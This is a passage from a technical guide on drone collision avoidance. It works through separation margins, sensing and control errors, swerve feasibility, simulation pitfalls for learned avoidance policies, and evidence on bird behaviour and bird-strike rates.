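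The vertical allowance in the smaller proposal looks insufficient. The proposal assumes a vertical GPS error of 5 m for each drone, or 33 ft in total, so drones that appear to be 34 ft apart vertically could be at almost the same height. Keeping them outside the 15 ft NMAC limit as well would take 48 ft. The horizontal allowance came from scaling up the vertical one and is more than large enough.

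The flight test checked the equipment more than these distances. Over six days the team flew 51 head-on encounters, with the drones separated by 50 ft in height for safety. They judged 36 successful, meaning the drone made a reasonable manoeuvre in time. Programming mistakes caused some failures, and faulty transmitters caused others, even though every transmitter had an FAA-accepted declaration of compliance. One transmitter omitted its heading, and another reported height above sea level where the standard calls for height above a mathematical model of the Earth. The two heights can differ by tens of metres, more than the height of either proposed cylinder.

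Remote ID also updates slowly. Bagnall and colleagues accepted reception as poor as one position report every five seconds. Two drones flying head-on with a closing speed of 30 m/s would get 150 m closer in that time.

### Building a margin from its parts

For a hazard without a standard volume, an engineer can add up everything that could use up the gap:

margin = drone's radius + hazard's half-width + sensing error + control error + allowance for airflow

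The radius has to include whatever the drone carries. Weinert and colleagues count a tethered payload as part of the aircraft's height, so the example drone exceeds their 12 ft limit whenever it lowers a parcel on a line longer than that. The 50 by 15 ft cylinder then no longer applies, and a gull could hit the line well below the drone.

Sensing error is the difference between the hazard's actual position relative to the drone and the tracker's estimate of that position. Control error is how far the drone strays from the path the policy commanded. Airflow matters most beneath a drone, where its downwash can push a smaller drone towards the ground, and near walls, which deflect the air back and disturb the drone's own flight. The examples below set the airflow allowance to zero, but an engineer should measure it before letting one drone pass beneath another.

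| Part (assumed values) | Gull | Mast |
|---|---|---|
| Drone's radius | 0.6 m | 0.6 m |
| Hazard's half-width | 0.7 m (half the wingspan) | 0 (the sensor measures to the surface) |
| Sensing error | 1.0 m | 0.5 m |
| Control error | Not included | 0.5 m |
| **Margin** | **2.3 m** | **1.6 m** |

The margin for the gull includes no allowance for control error because a drone swerving as hard as it can is not following a set path past the bird. Slow or imprecise control affects whether the drone can reach 2.3 m of separation in time, which is calculated separately.

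The gull in the earlier example hovers 3 m to the right of the drone's path, outside the 2.3 m margin, so the drone should fly on. If the tracking error were 2 m, the margin would be 3.3 m and the drone would need to move away. Better tracking therefore reduces avoidance manoeuvres as well as collisions.

The margin for the mast applies only if the drone can detect it. If the drone relies on a map instead, its GPS position error replaces the range error. Bagnall and colleagues give a horizontal accuracy of 2.5 m for a cheap receiver, which raises the margin to 3.6 m, not counting any error in the map.

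### When adding errors misleads

Adding the errors assumes that they all reach their limits at once and in the same direction. *Plan-and-Avoid* (Tekaslan, Atkins and Neogi, 2026) proves that this is safe, because the true distance exceeds the required distance whenever the estimated distance exceeds it by more than the relative position error. The proof holds for any distribution of errors, whether or not they are independent.

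Adding independent errors together can be too cautious, because they rarely peak at the same time. The usual alternative is the square root of the sum of their squares. For the mast, this gives √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71 m instead of 1.0 m, and a margin of 1.31 m. The body sizes still have to be added in full. Doubling the GPS error for two nearby drones can also be too cautious, because some satellite errors affect both receivers equally and cancel out.

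Whether the smaller margin is adequate depends on how often each error stays within 0.5 m. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and each stays within that limit 95% of the time. A drone that measures its distance from the mast as exactly 1.31 m, and tries to hold it, would then touch the mast in about one pass in 40. At 1.6 m it would touch in about one pass in 360. Even the "cautious" sum is therefore poor protection for a drone that passes many masts a day, unless the errors stay within 0.5 m far more than 95% of the time.

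Adding the error terms still gives too small a margin if one is missing or its limit is too low. For a moving hazard, the missing term is often the error in estimated velocity. The example drone reaches the gull in 1.6 seconds. In that time, an error of 0.5 m/s in the gull's estimated velocity becomes 0.8 m, which is most of the 1.0 m allowance. If the gull also accelerates sideways at a gentle 1 m/s², that adds another 1.3 m of error to its predicted position. Callari and colleagues note that for small drones the uncertainty around the closest point of approach can be as large as the manoeuvre available.

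Satellite positions can be much less accurate in cities, where signals bounce off buildings. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) allows for errors of up to 60 m along each horizontal axis for each drone. Two drones that report positions 120 m apart along one axis could therefore be in the same place. A fixed margin of a few metres cannot cover errors this large, so a drone in a city needs either a direct measurement of the other drone or a warning that its own position has become unreliable.

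### What a wide margin costs

An engineer who is unsure of the errors may be tempted to choose a very large margin. The cost rises quickly, because the number of birds that pass within a given distance grows with its square. The example drone and a gull touch when their centres are 1.3 m apart. If gulls pass at evenly scattered points around the drone, and it manoeuvres for every one inside the margin, the numbers are:

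| Margin | Manoeuvres for each collision that would have happened |
|---|---|
| 2.3 m | 3 |
| 5 m | 15 |
| 15 m | 133 |

Each needless manoeuvre uses battery charge and carries some risk. In dense traffic, avoiding one aircraft can cause a conflict with the next and start a domino effect (Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2025, *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*). These induced conflicts have to be counted against the margin that caused them.

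Wide margins also reduce the number of routes a drone can take. With a margin of 1.6 m on each side, the example drone can fly through a 3.2 m gap between two obstacles. With 15 m on each side, it would need a 30 m gap, so it could not fly in most gardens, and the power-line drone could not do its job.

A policy can get more safety from a modest margin if it does not steer only as far as the margin's edge. Rahman and colleagues compared two hand-written avoidance rules under position and velocity errors. One made the smallest velocity change that would take the drone to the boundary of the protected zone, and the other pushed the closest point of approach outwards. The second prevented more intrusions, most clearly when the aircraft approached each other slowly. They also found that a fixed threshold makes detection unreliable at its limit. When an intrusion was due exactly at the end of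 the look-ahead time, a single check detected it less than half the time. Repeated checks as the aircraft approach partly make up for this.

### Margins in research papers

Researchers often use much larger distances than DO-396. Rahman and colleagues put the usual separation for drones at 50 to 200 m. Zongo and Wei count any approach within 100 m horizontally as a near mid-air collision (NMAC), which is more than six times the 50 ft limit. Their distance is reasonable for traffic that shares positions by radio and adjusts its speed early, but a drop in their near-miss count can't be compared with a risk ratio measured on the smaller cylinder. Weinert and colleagues report that other papers use the term NMAC without defining it.

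*Optimal Take-off under Fuzzy Clearances* (2026) sets generous margins for birds too. It plans an aircraft's take-off around detected objects and gives each type its own radius. The radius is 5,556 m (three nautical miles) for an air vehicle and 2.5 times the bird's size plus 100 m for a small bird, so the constant makes up nearly all of the bird's radius. That radius may suit an aircraft on a runway with a long view ahead, but the example drone detects a gull at 30 m, when the gull would already be well inside it.

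## Checking that the drone can make the manoeuvre in time

A 2.3 m margin from a gull is useful only if the drone can move that far before the gull arrives. A commanded manoeuvre is kinematically feasible if the drone can complete it in the time left, given its real delays and its limits on tilt, thrust and speed. An engineer can check this with a short calculation before training any policy. If the drone fails, it needs a longer-range sensor, a lower speed or more agility, because more training will not help.

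### Stopping for a mast

The thrust T of a tilted drone has an upward part, T cos θ, which must equal the weight mg if the drone is to hold its height, and a sideways part, T sin θ. Dividing the sideways part by the mass gives the sideways acceleration, a = g tan θ, or 5.66 m/s² at the example drone's largest tilt of 30°. A drone that brakes from speed v after a total delay t_d needs a stopping distance of

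v t_d + v² / (2a)

The example drone covers 6 m during its total delay of 0.4 s and another 19.9 m while braking, so it stops in about 26 m. If it detects a mast at 30 m, the same distance as a bird, it can stop outside the 1.6 m mast margin with 2.5 m to spare. At cruising speed it covers those 2.5 m in 0.17 s, so a tracker that needs a few extra frames to confirm the mast could use up that distance. A thin wire is harder to detect. If the drone detected one at only 15 m, it would have to fly no faster than about 10 m/s.

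### Swerving for a gull

To avoid an approaching bird, the drone has to move out of its way. If the drone detects the bird at distance D and the two approach each other at a closing speed v_c, then

usable time = D / v_c − t_d

sideways movement = ½ a × (usable time)²

A gull flying head-on at 15 m/s closes on the cruising drone at a combined 30 m/s and reaches it in 1.0 s. The delays take 0.4 s, and the drone moves only 1.0 m sideways in the remaining 0.6 s. That is less than half the 2.3 m margin. It is also less than 1.3 m, the distance between centres at which the drone and the gull touch, so the drone could swerve correctly and still hit the gull's wing.

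Flying more slowly gives the drone more time:

| Drone's speed | Time until the gull arrives | Usable time | Sideways movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 1.0 s | 0.6 s | 1.0 m |
| 12 m/s | 1.1 s | 0.7 s | 1.4 m |
| 10 m/s | 1.2 s | 0.8 s | 1.8 m |
| 8 m/s | 1.3 s | 0.9 s | 2.3 m |
| 0 (hovering) | 2.0 s | 1.6 s | 7.2 m |

At 8 m/s the drone just reaches the margin. But it must already be flying that slowly when it detects the gull, because braking from 15 m/s after detection would delay the gull's arrival by only about 0.04 s. The operator would have to keep to 8 m/s wherever gulls are likely, and flights there would take almost twice as long.

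These figures are approximate and could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. The calculation assumes that the drone gains no sideways speed while it is tilting. If its acceleration instead builds up steadily during those 0.2 s, it moves 1.4 m at cruising speed and can keep the margin at up to 10 m/s. The calculation also assumes that the drone accelerates sideways until the gull has passed. In *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (Mandaokar and Rinner, 2026), the quadrotor accelerated for the first half of its sideways movement and slowed down for the second, so that it stopped where intended. If the example drone did the same, a 2.3 m movement would take 1.27 s of usable time instead of 0.90 s. An engineer should measure how the real drone responds to a sudden sideways command and use that response in the calculation.

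A head-on gull is the worst case because the drone has to create the whole margin by moving. If the gull would already miss by some distance, the drone only has to add the rest, so a 1.0 m movement is enough for a gull that would have passed 1.3 m away. This works only if the drone moves away from the gull. With a tracking error of 1.0 m, the drone may be unable to determine on which side a nearly head-on gull will pass. A swerve to the wrong side could turn a harmless 2 m pass into a collision.

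Reacting earlier does not always solve this problem, because a very early manoeuvre can be based on a poor prediction. In *Determining Required Surveillance Performance for Unmanned Aircraft Sense and Avoid*, Edwards and Mackay (2018) analysed larger unmanned aircraft whose sensors measure the direction of an intruder. The error in the predicted miss distance grew with the square of the time remaining, while the separation an aircraft could achieve eventually grew only in proportion to time.

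### Working back to a detection range or a speed limit

Rearranging the formula gives the detection distance that the drone needs in order to move sideways by a distance y:

D = v_c × (t_d + √(2y / a))

For the 2.3 m margin, the expression in brackets is 1.30 s. At a closing speed of 30 m/s, the drone therefore has to detect the gull at 39 m. An engineer could also change one of the other quantities:

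| Quantity changed on its own | Present value | Value needed to keep 2.3 m |
|---|---|---|
| Detection distance | 30 m | 39 m |
| Total delay | 0.4 s | 0.1 s |
| Largest tilt | 30° | 53° |
| Cruising speed | 15 m/s | 8 m/s |

A total delay of 0.1 s is unrealistic because tilting alone takes 0.2 s, and reaching 53° would take longer. A better sensor or a lower speed is more practical.

All these values depend on the bird's speed. Edwards and Mackay note that engineers often set detection-range requirements for the highest closing speed they expect. If a gull can fly at 20 m/s, the example drone must slow to 3 m/s to keep the margin.

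Mandaokar and Rinner use a slightly stricter formula, which adds the required separation to the detection distance. Without this addition, the drone finishes its swerve just as the object arrives, and just before that the two are closer than the required separation. For the example drone, the shortfall is only a few centimetres, so the addition is more cautious than necessary. It raises the required detection distance from 39 m to 41 m, or lowers the speed limit from 8 m/s to 6.3 m/s.

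### Studies of delay, range and safe speed

Researchers recognised long ago that a vehicle's sensing limits its safe speed. Kelly (1994), in *A Partial Analysis of the High Speed Autonomous Navigation*, argued that a fast vehicle must process sensor data at a rate that matches its speed and respond quickly enough to avoid obstacles. Falanga and colleagues, in *How Fast Is Too Fast* (2019), turned this into a speed limit for a robot that dodges a fixed obstacle without slowing down:

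v_max = D / (t_d + 2√(R / a))

Here R is the sideways distance the robot has to move. The factor of 2 appears because it accelerates sideways and then stops its sideways motion. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) added the time a quadrotor takes to rotate into the turn, and tested the resulting limits in flights past a single pole.

Much of this work aimed to reduce sensing delay. In 2020 a University of Zurich team reported a drone that reacted in 3.5 milliseconds (McNabb, 2020, *Sense and Avoid for Drones*). It used an event camera, which reports changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames. Mandaokar and Rinner point out that the 3.5 milliseconds covers only the processing of one batch of events, and excludes estimating the obstacle's position, tracking it and issuing a command.

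Shortening a delay that is already small also brings little benefit. Mandaokar and Rinner applied the speed formula to a drone that detects obstacles at 2 m and can accelerate at 10 m/s². Reducing the delay from 26 ms, for an ordinary camera, to 7 ms, for an event camera, raised the speed limit only from 3.38 to 3.49 m/s. Doubling the detection range doubled the limit. The example drone's delay is much longer, so shortening it would help more, but removing its entire 0.2 s of sensing and deciding would help no more than extending its detection range by 6 m.

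A slow sensor can detect the object later, leaving the drone less time to avoid it. Mandaokar and Rinner replayed recordings of 300 balls thrown at a stationary drone. Using all 100 radar frames per second, the system reacted early enough to satisfy their formula for 283 throws, assuming each was exactly head-on. Using only every third frame, it did so for 183.

They also flew the drone, which avoided the ball in all 20 indoor and all 39 outdoor trials, at closing speeds of up to 14.6 m/s. In forward flight outdoors, however, it reacted early enough to satisfy the formula in only 8 of 15 trials. The formula gives a distance that is sufficient but not always necessary, because it assumes a perfectly head-on throw and ignores the drone's braking. The drone could accelerate at 15 m/s², nearly three times as hard as the example drone. When the researchers recalculated the required distance for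 nine of the forward flights using an acceleration of 5 m/s², the number that satisfied the formula fell from four to two.

Planning delay matters more at high speed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe*, simulated flights through a forest using a conventional method that builds a map and then plans a path. The method succeeded almost every time at 3 m/s, but in as few as 0 of 25 flights at 9 to 12 m/s among dense trees. They attribute the failures mainly to the distance the drone covered before each new plan was ready.

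The drone may have plenty of time to avoid larger or more visible intruders. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) describes a multi-camera system that reliably detects a six-rotor drone at 287 m. In a head-on encounter, that leaves 14.35 seconds, enough for the example drone to move aside easily. The example drone has difficulty with gulls because it is assumed to detect them at 30 m. An engineer would have to replace that assumption with measurements.

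Buildings can also shorten the detection distance, because no sensor can detect a crane behind a wall. A single speed limit has to be low enough for the corner with the shortest detection distance on the route. In *Learning Speed Adaptation for Flight in Clutter* (2024), a learned component instead slowed the drone at the corner of a wall and let it speed up as more of the hidden area came into view. With a constant limit of 2.5 m/s, the drone failed half its trials among dense, large obstacles.

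### Thrust, wind, view and descent

The drone cannot always reach the 5.66 m/s² in the calculation. Tilting takes extra thrust. At 30° the drone needs 1.15 times its hovering thrust, and at 53° about 1.65 times. If n is its maximum thrust divided by its weight, the greatest sideways acceleration at constant height is

a_max = g √(n² − 1)

Suppose the example drone can produce thrust equal to twice its weight when empty. A parcel with half the drone's mass reduces n to 1.33 and the maximum acceleration to 8.7 m/s². If a drop in battery voltage then cuts thrust by 15%, that maximum falls to 5.2 m/s². The drone would lose height at 30° of tilt and have no thrust left to steady itself. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) lists voltage fluctuations among the reasons simulators do not perfectly reproduce a quadrotor's behaviour.

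Wind also uses up part of the available tilt. A drone that has to lean 10° into a crosswind to stay on its route has only 3.9 m/s² left for a swerve into the wind, but can accelerate at 7.4 m/s² with the wind. At 8 m/s, it would move 1.6 m upwind before a head-on gull arrived, compared with 2.3 m in still air. The policy should account for the wind when it chooses a side.

The detection distance is useful only in directions that the sensor covers. A camera with an 89° field of view, like the one in ClearNav, covers 44.5° on either side of straight ahead. A gull on a collision course that crosses the example drone's path at a right angle and at the same speed stays 45° to the side until impact, so it would never enter the camera's view. Slowing the drone to 8 m/s makes this worse, because the gull would then be 62° to the side.

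When the drone tilts, its sensor tilts too. The radar that Mandaokar and Rinner used covers about 20° above and below its centre line, and their drone tilted by 35° to 64° in forward flight. If the example drone carried this radar mounted level, it would lose sight of a mast as soon as it tilted back 30° to brake. Li and colleagues warn that a drone may crash if it loses sight of an approaching obstacle, so they rewarded their policy for flying in the direction its camera faced.

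The drone could also dodge by climbing or descending, which requires a change of thrust but no tilt. If the example drone halved its thrust 0.2 s after detecting a head-on gull, it would drop about 1.6 m before the gull arrived, compared with 1.0 m if it dodged sideways. This ignores the short time the motors take to slow down. But a multirotor that descends steeply and fast can lose lift by sinking into the air its propellers have pushed down. The danger is greatest near a hover, since forward flight carries the drone out of this air. The drone also needs clear space below it, which it may not have over a garden.

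### When a collision is already unavoidable

In some situations the drone will collide whatever it does next. The robotics paper *Inevitable collision states* introduced that term for them, and takes into account how both the robot and the obstacles move. These states are easy to find for a vehicle that can only brake, because it will hit anything closer than its stopping distance. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, shows that the region where a collision is inevitable grows with the square of the speed, and adds that a vehicle that can also swerve may still avoid a small obstacle.

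The example drone, flying at 15 m/s and holding its height, can no longer avoid a wide wall once it is within about 26.5 m of it. It can still swerve past a thin mast until it is about 13 m away. To avoid a gull approaching exactly head-on, it must start to swerve while the gull is at least 29 to 32 m away, depending on how much sideways speed the drone gains while tilting. The drone first detects such a gull at about that distance, so it has little or no time to start a sideways swerve.

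Engineers use reachable sets to find these situations for a more complicated aircraft. *Reachable Set Approach to Collision Avoidance for UAVs* (Zhou, 2015) defines a reachable set as all the states a system can reach from given starting states, with given limits on its controls and on outside disturbances. After 0.6 s of usable time, the example drone's reachable positions extend 1.0 m to each side of its original path. If all of them lie within the gull's path, the drone cannot avoid the gull by moving sideways.

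Engineers can also compute backwards from a collision to find the relative positions and velocities that can lead to it. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (2015) does this for two quadrotors with limits on acceleration and speed. The problem has six dimensions, and the amount of computation grows quickly as dimensions are added. LaValle notes that planning software usually checks only for collision with the obstacle itself, because the region where collision is unavoidable is too complicated to compute.

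A simpler approach is to ensure the drone always has a safe path to follow. In *Safe, Aggressive Quadrotor Flight via Reachability-based Trajectory Design* (2019), every planned path ends in a hover. If the quadrotor cannot find a new safe path in time, it finishes the old one and stops. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover, so *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) requires a safe path it can follow indefinitely.

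A gull can still hit a drone that hovers, and may hit one that swerves if the gull turns too. A gull that accelerates sideways at 3 m/s² moves 1.5 m in one second, which is further than the cruising drone can move in the same encounter. If the gull could turn either way, the engineer can only estimate how likely the drone is to avoid it.

### Policies that learn impossible manoeuvres

Many researchers train avoidance policies on a point mass, a simulated drone with no body to tilt. In the simplest version, the point mass immediately adopts whatever velocity the policy commands. LaValle notes that when a system has no momentum, the region of unavoidable collision shrinks to the obstacle itself, so the simulated drone can escape from anywhere outside the obstacle.

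Suppose an engineer trains the example drone's policy this way and allows it sideways speeds of up to 15 m/s. The point mass can move 2.3 m in 0.15 s, so it can wait until a head-on gull is 4.6 m away before dodging. If the reward function penalizes leaving the planned route, it favours waiting that long, but the real drone would still be tilting when the gull hit it.

Alarcon Granadeno and Cleland-Huang (2026), in *DOBB*, measured the effect of this mistake. They trained a policy for simulated agents that moved in two dimensions and responded instantly to commands, then tested it in scenarios with ten agents. The policy failed, by colliding or running out of time, in 1.8% of scenarios. When they gave the agents realistic limits on acceleration and turning, the same policy failed in more than 80%. Policies trained with those limits failed in about 10% to 12% of the same scenarios. The agents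 flew at only 0.5 to 2 m/s and were not multirotors, so the exact figures do not apply to the example drone.

The remedy was to give the policy a box around each agent that includes the space the agent needs to stop. This space accounts for the agent's response delay and the time its braking takes to build up, because the usual stopping-distance formula, v²/(2a), assumes that full braking begins at once. The complete method reduced failures to between 1.7% and 4.5% across the test environments.

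How much harm a point-mass model does depends on how crude it is. *DiffAero* (2025) trained policies on a point-mass model with continuous dynamics, chosen because it made training faster and more stable, and then flew them successfully on a real quadrotor, including through a cluttered course. With moderate random variation in the simulated drone, its response closely matched the real drone's. Li and colleagues say that the mismatch becomes serious at high speed, when the drone has to tilt steeply and its controller can no longer follow the commanded path.

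Other researchers put the missing physics into the training simulator. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Time-optimal Flight in Cluttered Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, simulated the drone's rotation, air drag and the time its rotors take to change thrust. Li and colleagues also included the delay before commands reach the motors, and their policy later flew outdoors at up to 7.5 m/s. The policy in *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) issues 60 commands per second, and the simulator applied each one a step late, a delay of about 17 ms. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalized abrupt changes in acceleration, because flight controllers follow erratic commands poorly.

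An engineer who receives a trained policy can look for impossible manoeuvres in several ways:

- Compare the commanded acceleration with the acceleration that the drone achieves. A policy that asks the example drone for 10 m/s of sideways speed within 0.6 s is asking for 16.7 m/s², which would take a tilt of almost 60°.
- Count how often the tilt, the thrust or a motor reaches its limit. An emergency swerve should use the full tilt, but frequent saturation in ordinary flight suggests that the policy expects a more agile drone.
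- Replay the training encounters in a full dynamics model, with the heaviest parcel, a weak battery and wind. New collisions reveal manoeuvres that worked only for the point mass.
- Calculate, for each simulated collision, whether the drone could still have avoided the hazard when it first detected it. If it could, the engineer should look at the tracker, the policy and the flight controller. If it could not, the drone needs a better sensor or a lower speed limit.

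The same calculation matters for a safety filter, a component that alters a policy's command when it would break a stated safety condition. Rahmadiansah (2026) proves in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* that such a filter keeps a simulated quadrotor clear of fixed obstacles if there is always a safe command within the quadrotor's acceleration limit. A quadrotor that approaches an obstacle too fast may have no such command, even while it is still outside the margin.

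## Modelling the birds, drones and fixed obstacles it will meet

Whether the example drone hits a gull depends partly on what the gull does in the last second. Engineers therefore need a model of each hazard that covers how it moves, how far away the drone detects it and whether it reacts to the drone. They often use the same models to train the policy and to measure its risk ratio, so an error in the models can go unnoticed. If every simulated gull flies straight, a policy that cannot cope with a turning gull will still get a good risk ratio.

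### How birds fly

Mossaberi, Metz and Armanini (2025), in *Evaluating UAM–Wildlife Collision Prevention Efficacy with Fast-Time Simulations*, treat 20 m/s horizontally and 5 m/s vertically as upper limits for typical European birds in sustained flight. In their data, from a radar at a Dutch air base, about 98% of bird tracks exceeded one of these limits at least once, and 45% of all recorded points were over a limit. Some of this is probably measurement error, since few birds can spend almost half their time diving or sprinting. But removing every point over the limits would also remove real dives.

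A bird's sideways acceleration determines how far it can veer from a straight line. In *Assessment of LiDAR-Based Sensing Technologies in Bird–Drone Collision Scenarios*, Seoane, Aldao and colleagues (2024) allowed accelerations of up to 5 m/s² on hand-designed flight paths and 2 m/s² on random ones. In the one second between detection and impact, a head-on gull could move 2.5 m sideways at the higher limit or 1.0 m at the lower one. Either distance is enough to cancel out the example drone's swerve.

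Birds in a flock also turn together. In *A robotic falcon induces similar collective escape responses in different bird species*, researchers chased flocks of gulls, lapwings, starlings and crows with a falcon-shaped robot and an ordinary drone. Flocks made more collective escape manoeuvres when the pursuer spent more of the chase actively hunting them, except among crows and their relatives. A simulation that moves each bird independently would leave gaps between birds that a real flock may not leave.

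A flock is also much wider than a gull. If the example drone meets the middle of a flock 10 m across, it has to move about 6.6 m sideways, including its own radius and 1 m of sensing error. It would need to detect the flock at 58 m, almost twice the assumed detection range for a single bird.

### Birds that flee, ignore the drone or attack it

Researchers who survey birds with drones have recorded how the birds react. *Drones, automatic counting tools, and artificial neural networks in wildlife population censusing* reports that birds reacted in 181 of 343 cases, mostly by moving slowly away or flying a short distance. They left the area or attacked the drone in 52 cases (15%). *Response of colonial Peruvian guano birds to flying UAVs* found that cormorants, boobies and pelicans in Peru were calmer, showing discomfort in 26% of 507 flights and taking off in only about 4%.

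In *Evaluation of unmanned aerial vehicle shape, flight path and camera type*, waterfowl rarely fled from a drone unless it took off straight towards them at a height of 10–15 m. But most of them took flight at once when a bird of prey flew over at the drones' altitude. A drone can therefore meet a rising flock that something else has disturbed.

Some birds react only when the drone is very close. *Drones as a tool to study and monitor endangered Grey Crowned Cranes* reports that, as a drone descended towards cranes, moving or flying away became their most likely response only at a height of 9 m. The example drone covers 9 m in 0.6 s at cruising speed.

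Seoane and colleagues also describe 97 hours of drone flights in Australia by Lyons and colleagues (2018). Large breeding colonies caused few problems, but some birds that nested alone were aggressive, and a bird of prey attacked a fixed-wing drone. Routing flights around colonies would not avoid these birds. Assuming that a bird will fly straight also works badly when it attacks, because it keeps steering towards the drone.

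Most of this evidence comes from survey flights over birds on the ground or on water, so it is of little use for predicting how a gull already in the air will react when it meets a delivery drone at 15 m/s. Mossaberi and colleagues expect birds to react less to small, quiet aircraft but to have more time to escape from slow ones. Both effects would apply to a delivery drone, which is small, quiet and slow.

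A policy should therefore not rely on the bird to get out of the way. Engineers can simulate birds that ignore the drone, flee to either side or attack. They should report a risk ratio for each behaviour, because any assumed mixture of behaviours would be a guess.

### Detecting a bird with LiDAR

The example drone is assumed to detect a bird at 30 m, and the study by Seoane and colleagues gives that figure some support. They simulated a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. It works in the dark and, unlike an ordinary camera, measures distance directly.

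Their software traced the pulses from a lightweight commercial LiDAR to three-dimensional models of a pigeon, a falcon and a gull. The drone flew at 5 m/s, and each bird approached on six collision paths:

- head-on, with both level
- head-on, with the bird descending at 3°
- from the side, with the bird descending at 3°
- from the side, with the bird on a level curve
- from the side, with the drone on a level curve
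- from the side, with the bird on a curve that changed height

The researchers also generated 300 random encounters for each species. They limited climbs and descents to 15°, so the encounters did not include a falcon in a steep dive.

The LiDAR detected all three birds at about 30 m, with an average position error of around 1 m, but its first measurements were less accurate. On the level head-on path, it missed the pigeon for the first 0.7 s. For the next half second, too few pulses hit the bird to locate it well, and the error reached 1.6 m before falling to about 0.1 m. If a gull's track took as long to settle, the gull would come 15 m closer to the example drone, which is half the detection distance.

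Errors grew with relative speed. In the random encounters, the average position error stayed below 0.4 m for the pigeon but reached 1.7 m for the faster falcon. The gull's size helped less than one might expect, because many pulses bounced off its wings instead of the middle of its body. Seoane and colleagues conclude that errors stay below 0.8 m in position and 1.6 m/s in speed at ranges up to 50 m, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.7 m error they report for the falcon. A velocity error of 1.6 m/s would add 1.6 m of position error in one second, more than the 1.0 m that the gull margin allows for sensing.

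The real sensor would probably do worse on the example drone, which flies three times as fast as the simulated one. The researchers also kept every bird inside the field of view and have not yet added the reflectivity of different materials to the simulator. Reflectivity can affect tracking, as it did in the OmniRisk flights, where a weakly reflecting foam ball was harder to track.

### The BlueSky study of bird avoidance

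Mossaberi and colleagues tested a complete avoidance system against recorded bird movements in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator. Simulating a day of flying took about an hour. The aircraft were air taxis 12 to 14 m across, and the system followed hand-written rules.

The system draws a caution zone around the aircraft that grows with the relative speed of the bird:

horizontal radius = aircraft's width + 10 s × relative horizontal speed

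When a bird enters this zone ahead of a cruising air taxi, the taxi stops and hovers for 20 s. It climbs if the bird is below it and descends if the bird is above. The system also delays take-off in 30 s steps while birds are near the first 500 m of the route.

One study took a 6.6 km route between Eindhoven Airport and the city's railway station, with a cruising height of 300 m, and moved it on the map to Leeuwarden Air Base, where a radar had tracked birds on 84 days in 2023. In simulation, four types of air taxi flew the route throughout each of those days, with and without the avoidance system, for a total of 672 runs.

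| Result | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Bird strikes in all runs | 412 | 143 |
| Average reduction in the strike rate | – | 62% |
| Average delay per flight | – | About 15 s, mostly before take-off |

A 62% reduction is a risk ratio of about 0.38, whereas the earlier suburban example needed 0.10. Of the 143 remaining strikes, 39 involved birds that the system ignored because they were flying faster than its limits. The researchers excluded these birds because stopping and hovering is not a suitable response to them, but a designer who does this still has to count the strikes.

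Mossaberi and colleagues call the 62% an upper bound. They assumed that the aircraft detected every bird immediately, at distances of up to 1,111 m, and that a human pilot resolved some conflicts without fail. None of the simulated birds reacted to the aircraft. An earlier study by Metz overestimated bird strikes threefold, partly because its simulated birds didn't react either.

The researchers also found a correlation of 0.36 between the monthly pattern of strikes and the air base's own records. With only eleven months to compare, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

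The 62% does not apply to the example drone. For a head-on gull, the drone's caution zone would extend about 300 m, but the drone can detect the gull only within about 30 m. By the time it did, it could not even stop before the gull arrived. The finding that bird activity peaked around dawn and dusk may apply better, and an operator can schedule flights around those hours.

The study also supports a rough estimate of how often birds would hit a small drone that made no attempt to avoid them. Without avoidance, the multicopter air taxi had 25.7 strikes per 10,000 flights. BlueSky counted a strike when a bird came within 12 m horizontally and 2.3 m vertically, which gives the air taxi a frontal target area of about 110 m². By the same rule, the example drone's target area is about 1.9 m². Scaling the air taxi's strike rate by area and adjusting for the drone's speed gives about 0.0004 strikes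 per flight hour.

The suburban example assumed 0.01 strikes per flight hour, about 25 times as many. At the lower rate, expected deaths without bird avoidance fall from five to about 0.2 per million flight hours, which is within the limit of 0.5.

This scaling is crude because it uses radar tracks of birds around an air base, mostly at 300 m, and one track may be a whole flock. The strike rate could be far higher on a route past nesting gulls at roof height. Even so, a 25-fold uncertainty in the strike rate matters more than most improvements to the policy.

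Flying higher would do little to help a small drone avoid birds. *Wildlife Strikes Involving Civil Rotorcraft* (2025) gives a rule of thumb, derived from transport aircraft, that each extra 1,000 ft of height cuts the probability of a strike by 34%. If the rule held near the ground, climbing from 60 m to 120 m would cut that probability by only 8%.

The FAA has also funded research on requirements for avoiding birds. ASSURE's *Develop Bird Strike Avoidance Requirements for Remotely Piloted Advanced Air Mobility Operations* aims to propose technical requirements and explore whether existing DAA technology could avoid flocks and large birds. The project's page has no results, so applicants have no requirement to adopt from it yet.

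### Other drones

Another drone may follow a route, hover or swerve, and it may or may not broadcast its position. If it does, the policy can use the reported position, subject to the errors and delays of Remote ID. If it doesn't, the policy has to rely on onboard sensors to detect it. *Detect and Avoid function for UAVs using ACAS Xu for Non-Cooperative Targets* (Crippa, Baiguera and colleagues, 2025) combines a radar with an infrared camera to detect such drones, and tests the combination in simulation.

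A drone's current velocity predicts its path poorly if it is about to turn or stop over a customer's garden. A policy should therefore allow for the other drone's full range of acceleration unless it has received that drone's flight plan. A multirotor as agile as the example drone could depart from its predicted path by almost 3 m in one second at maximum tilt.

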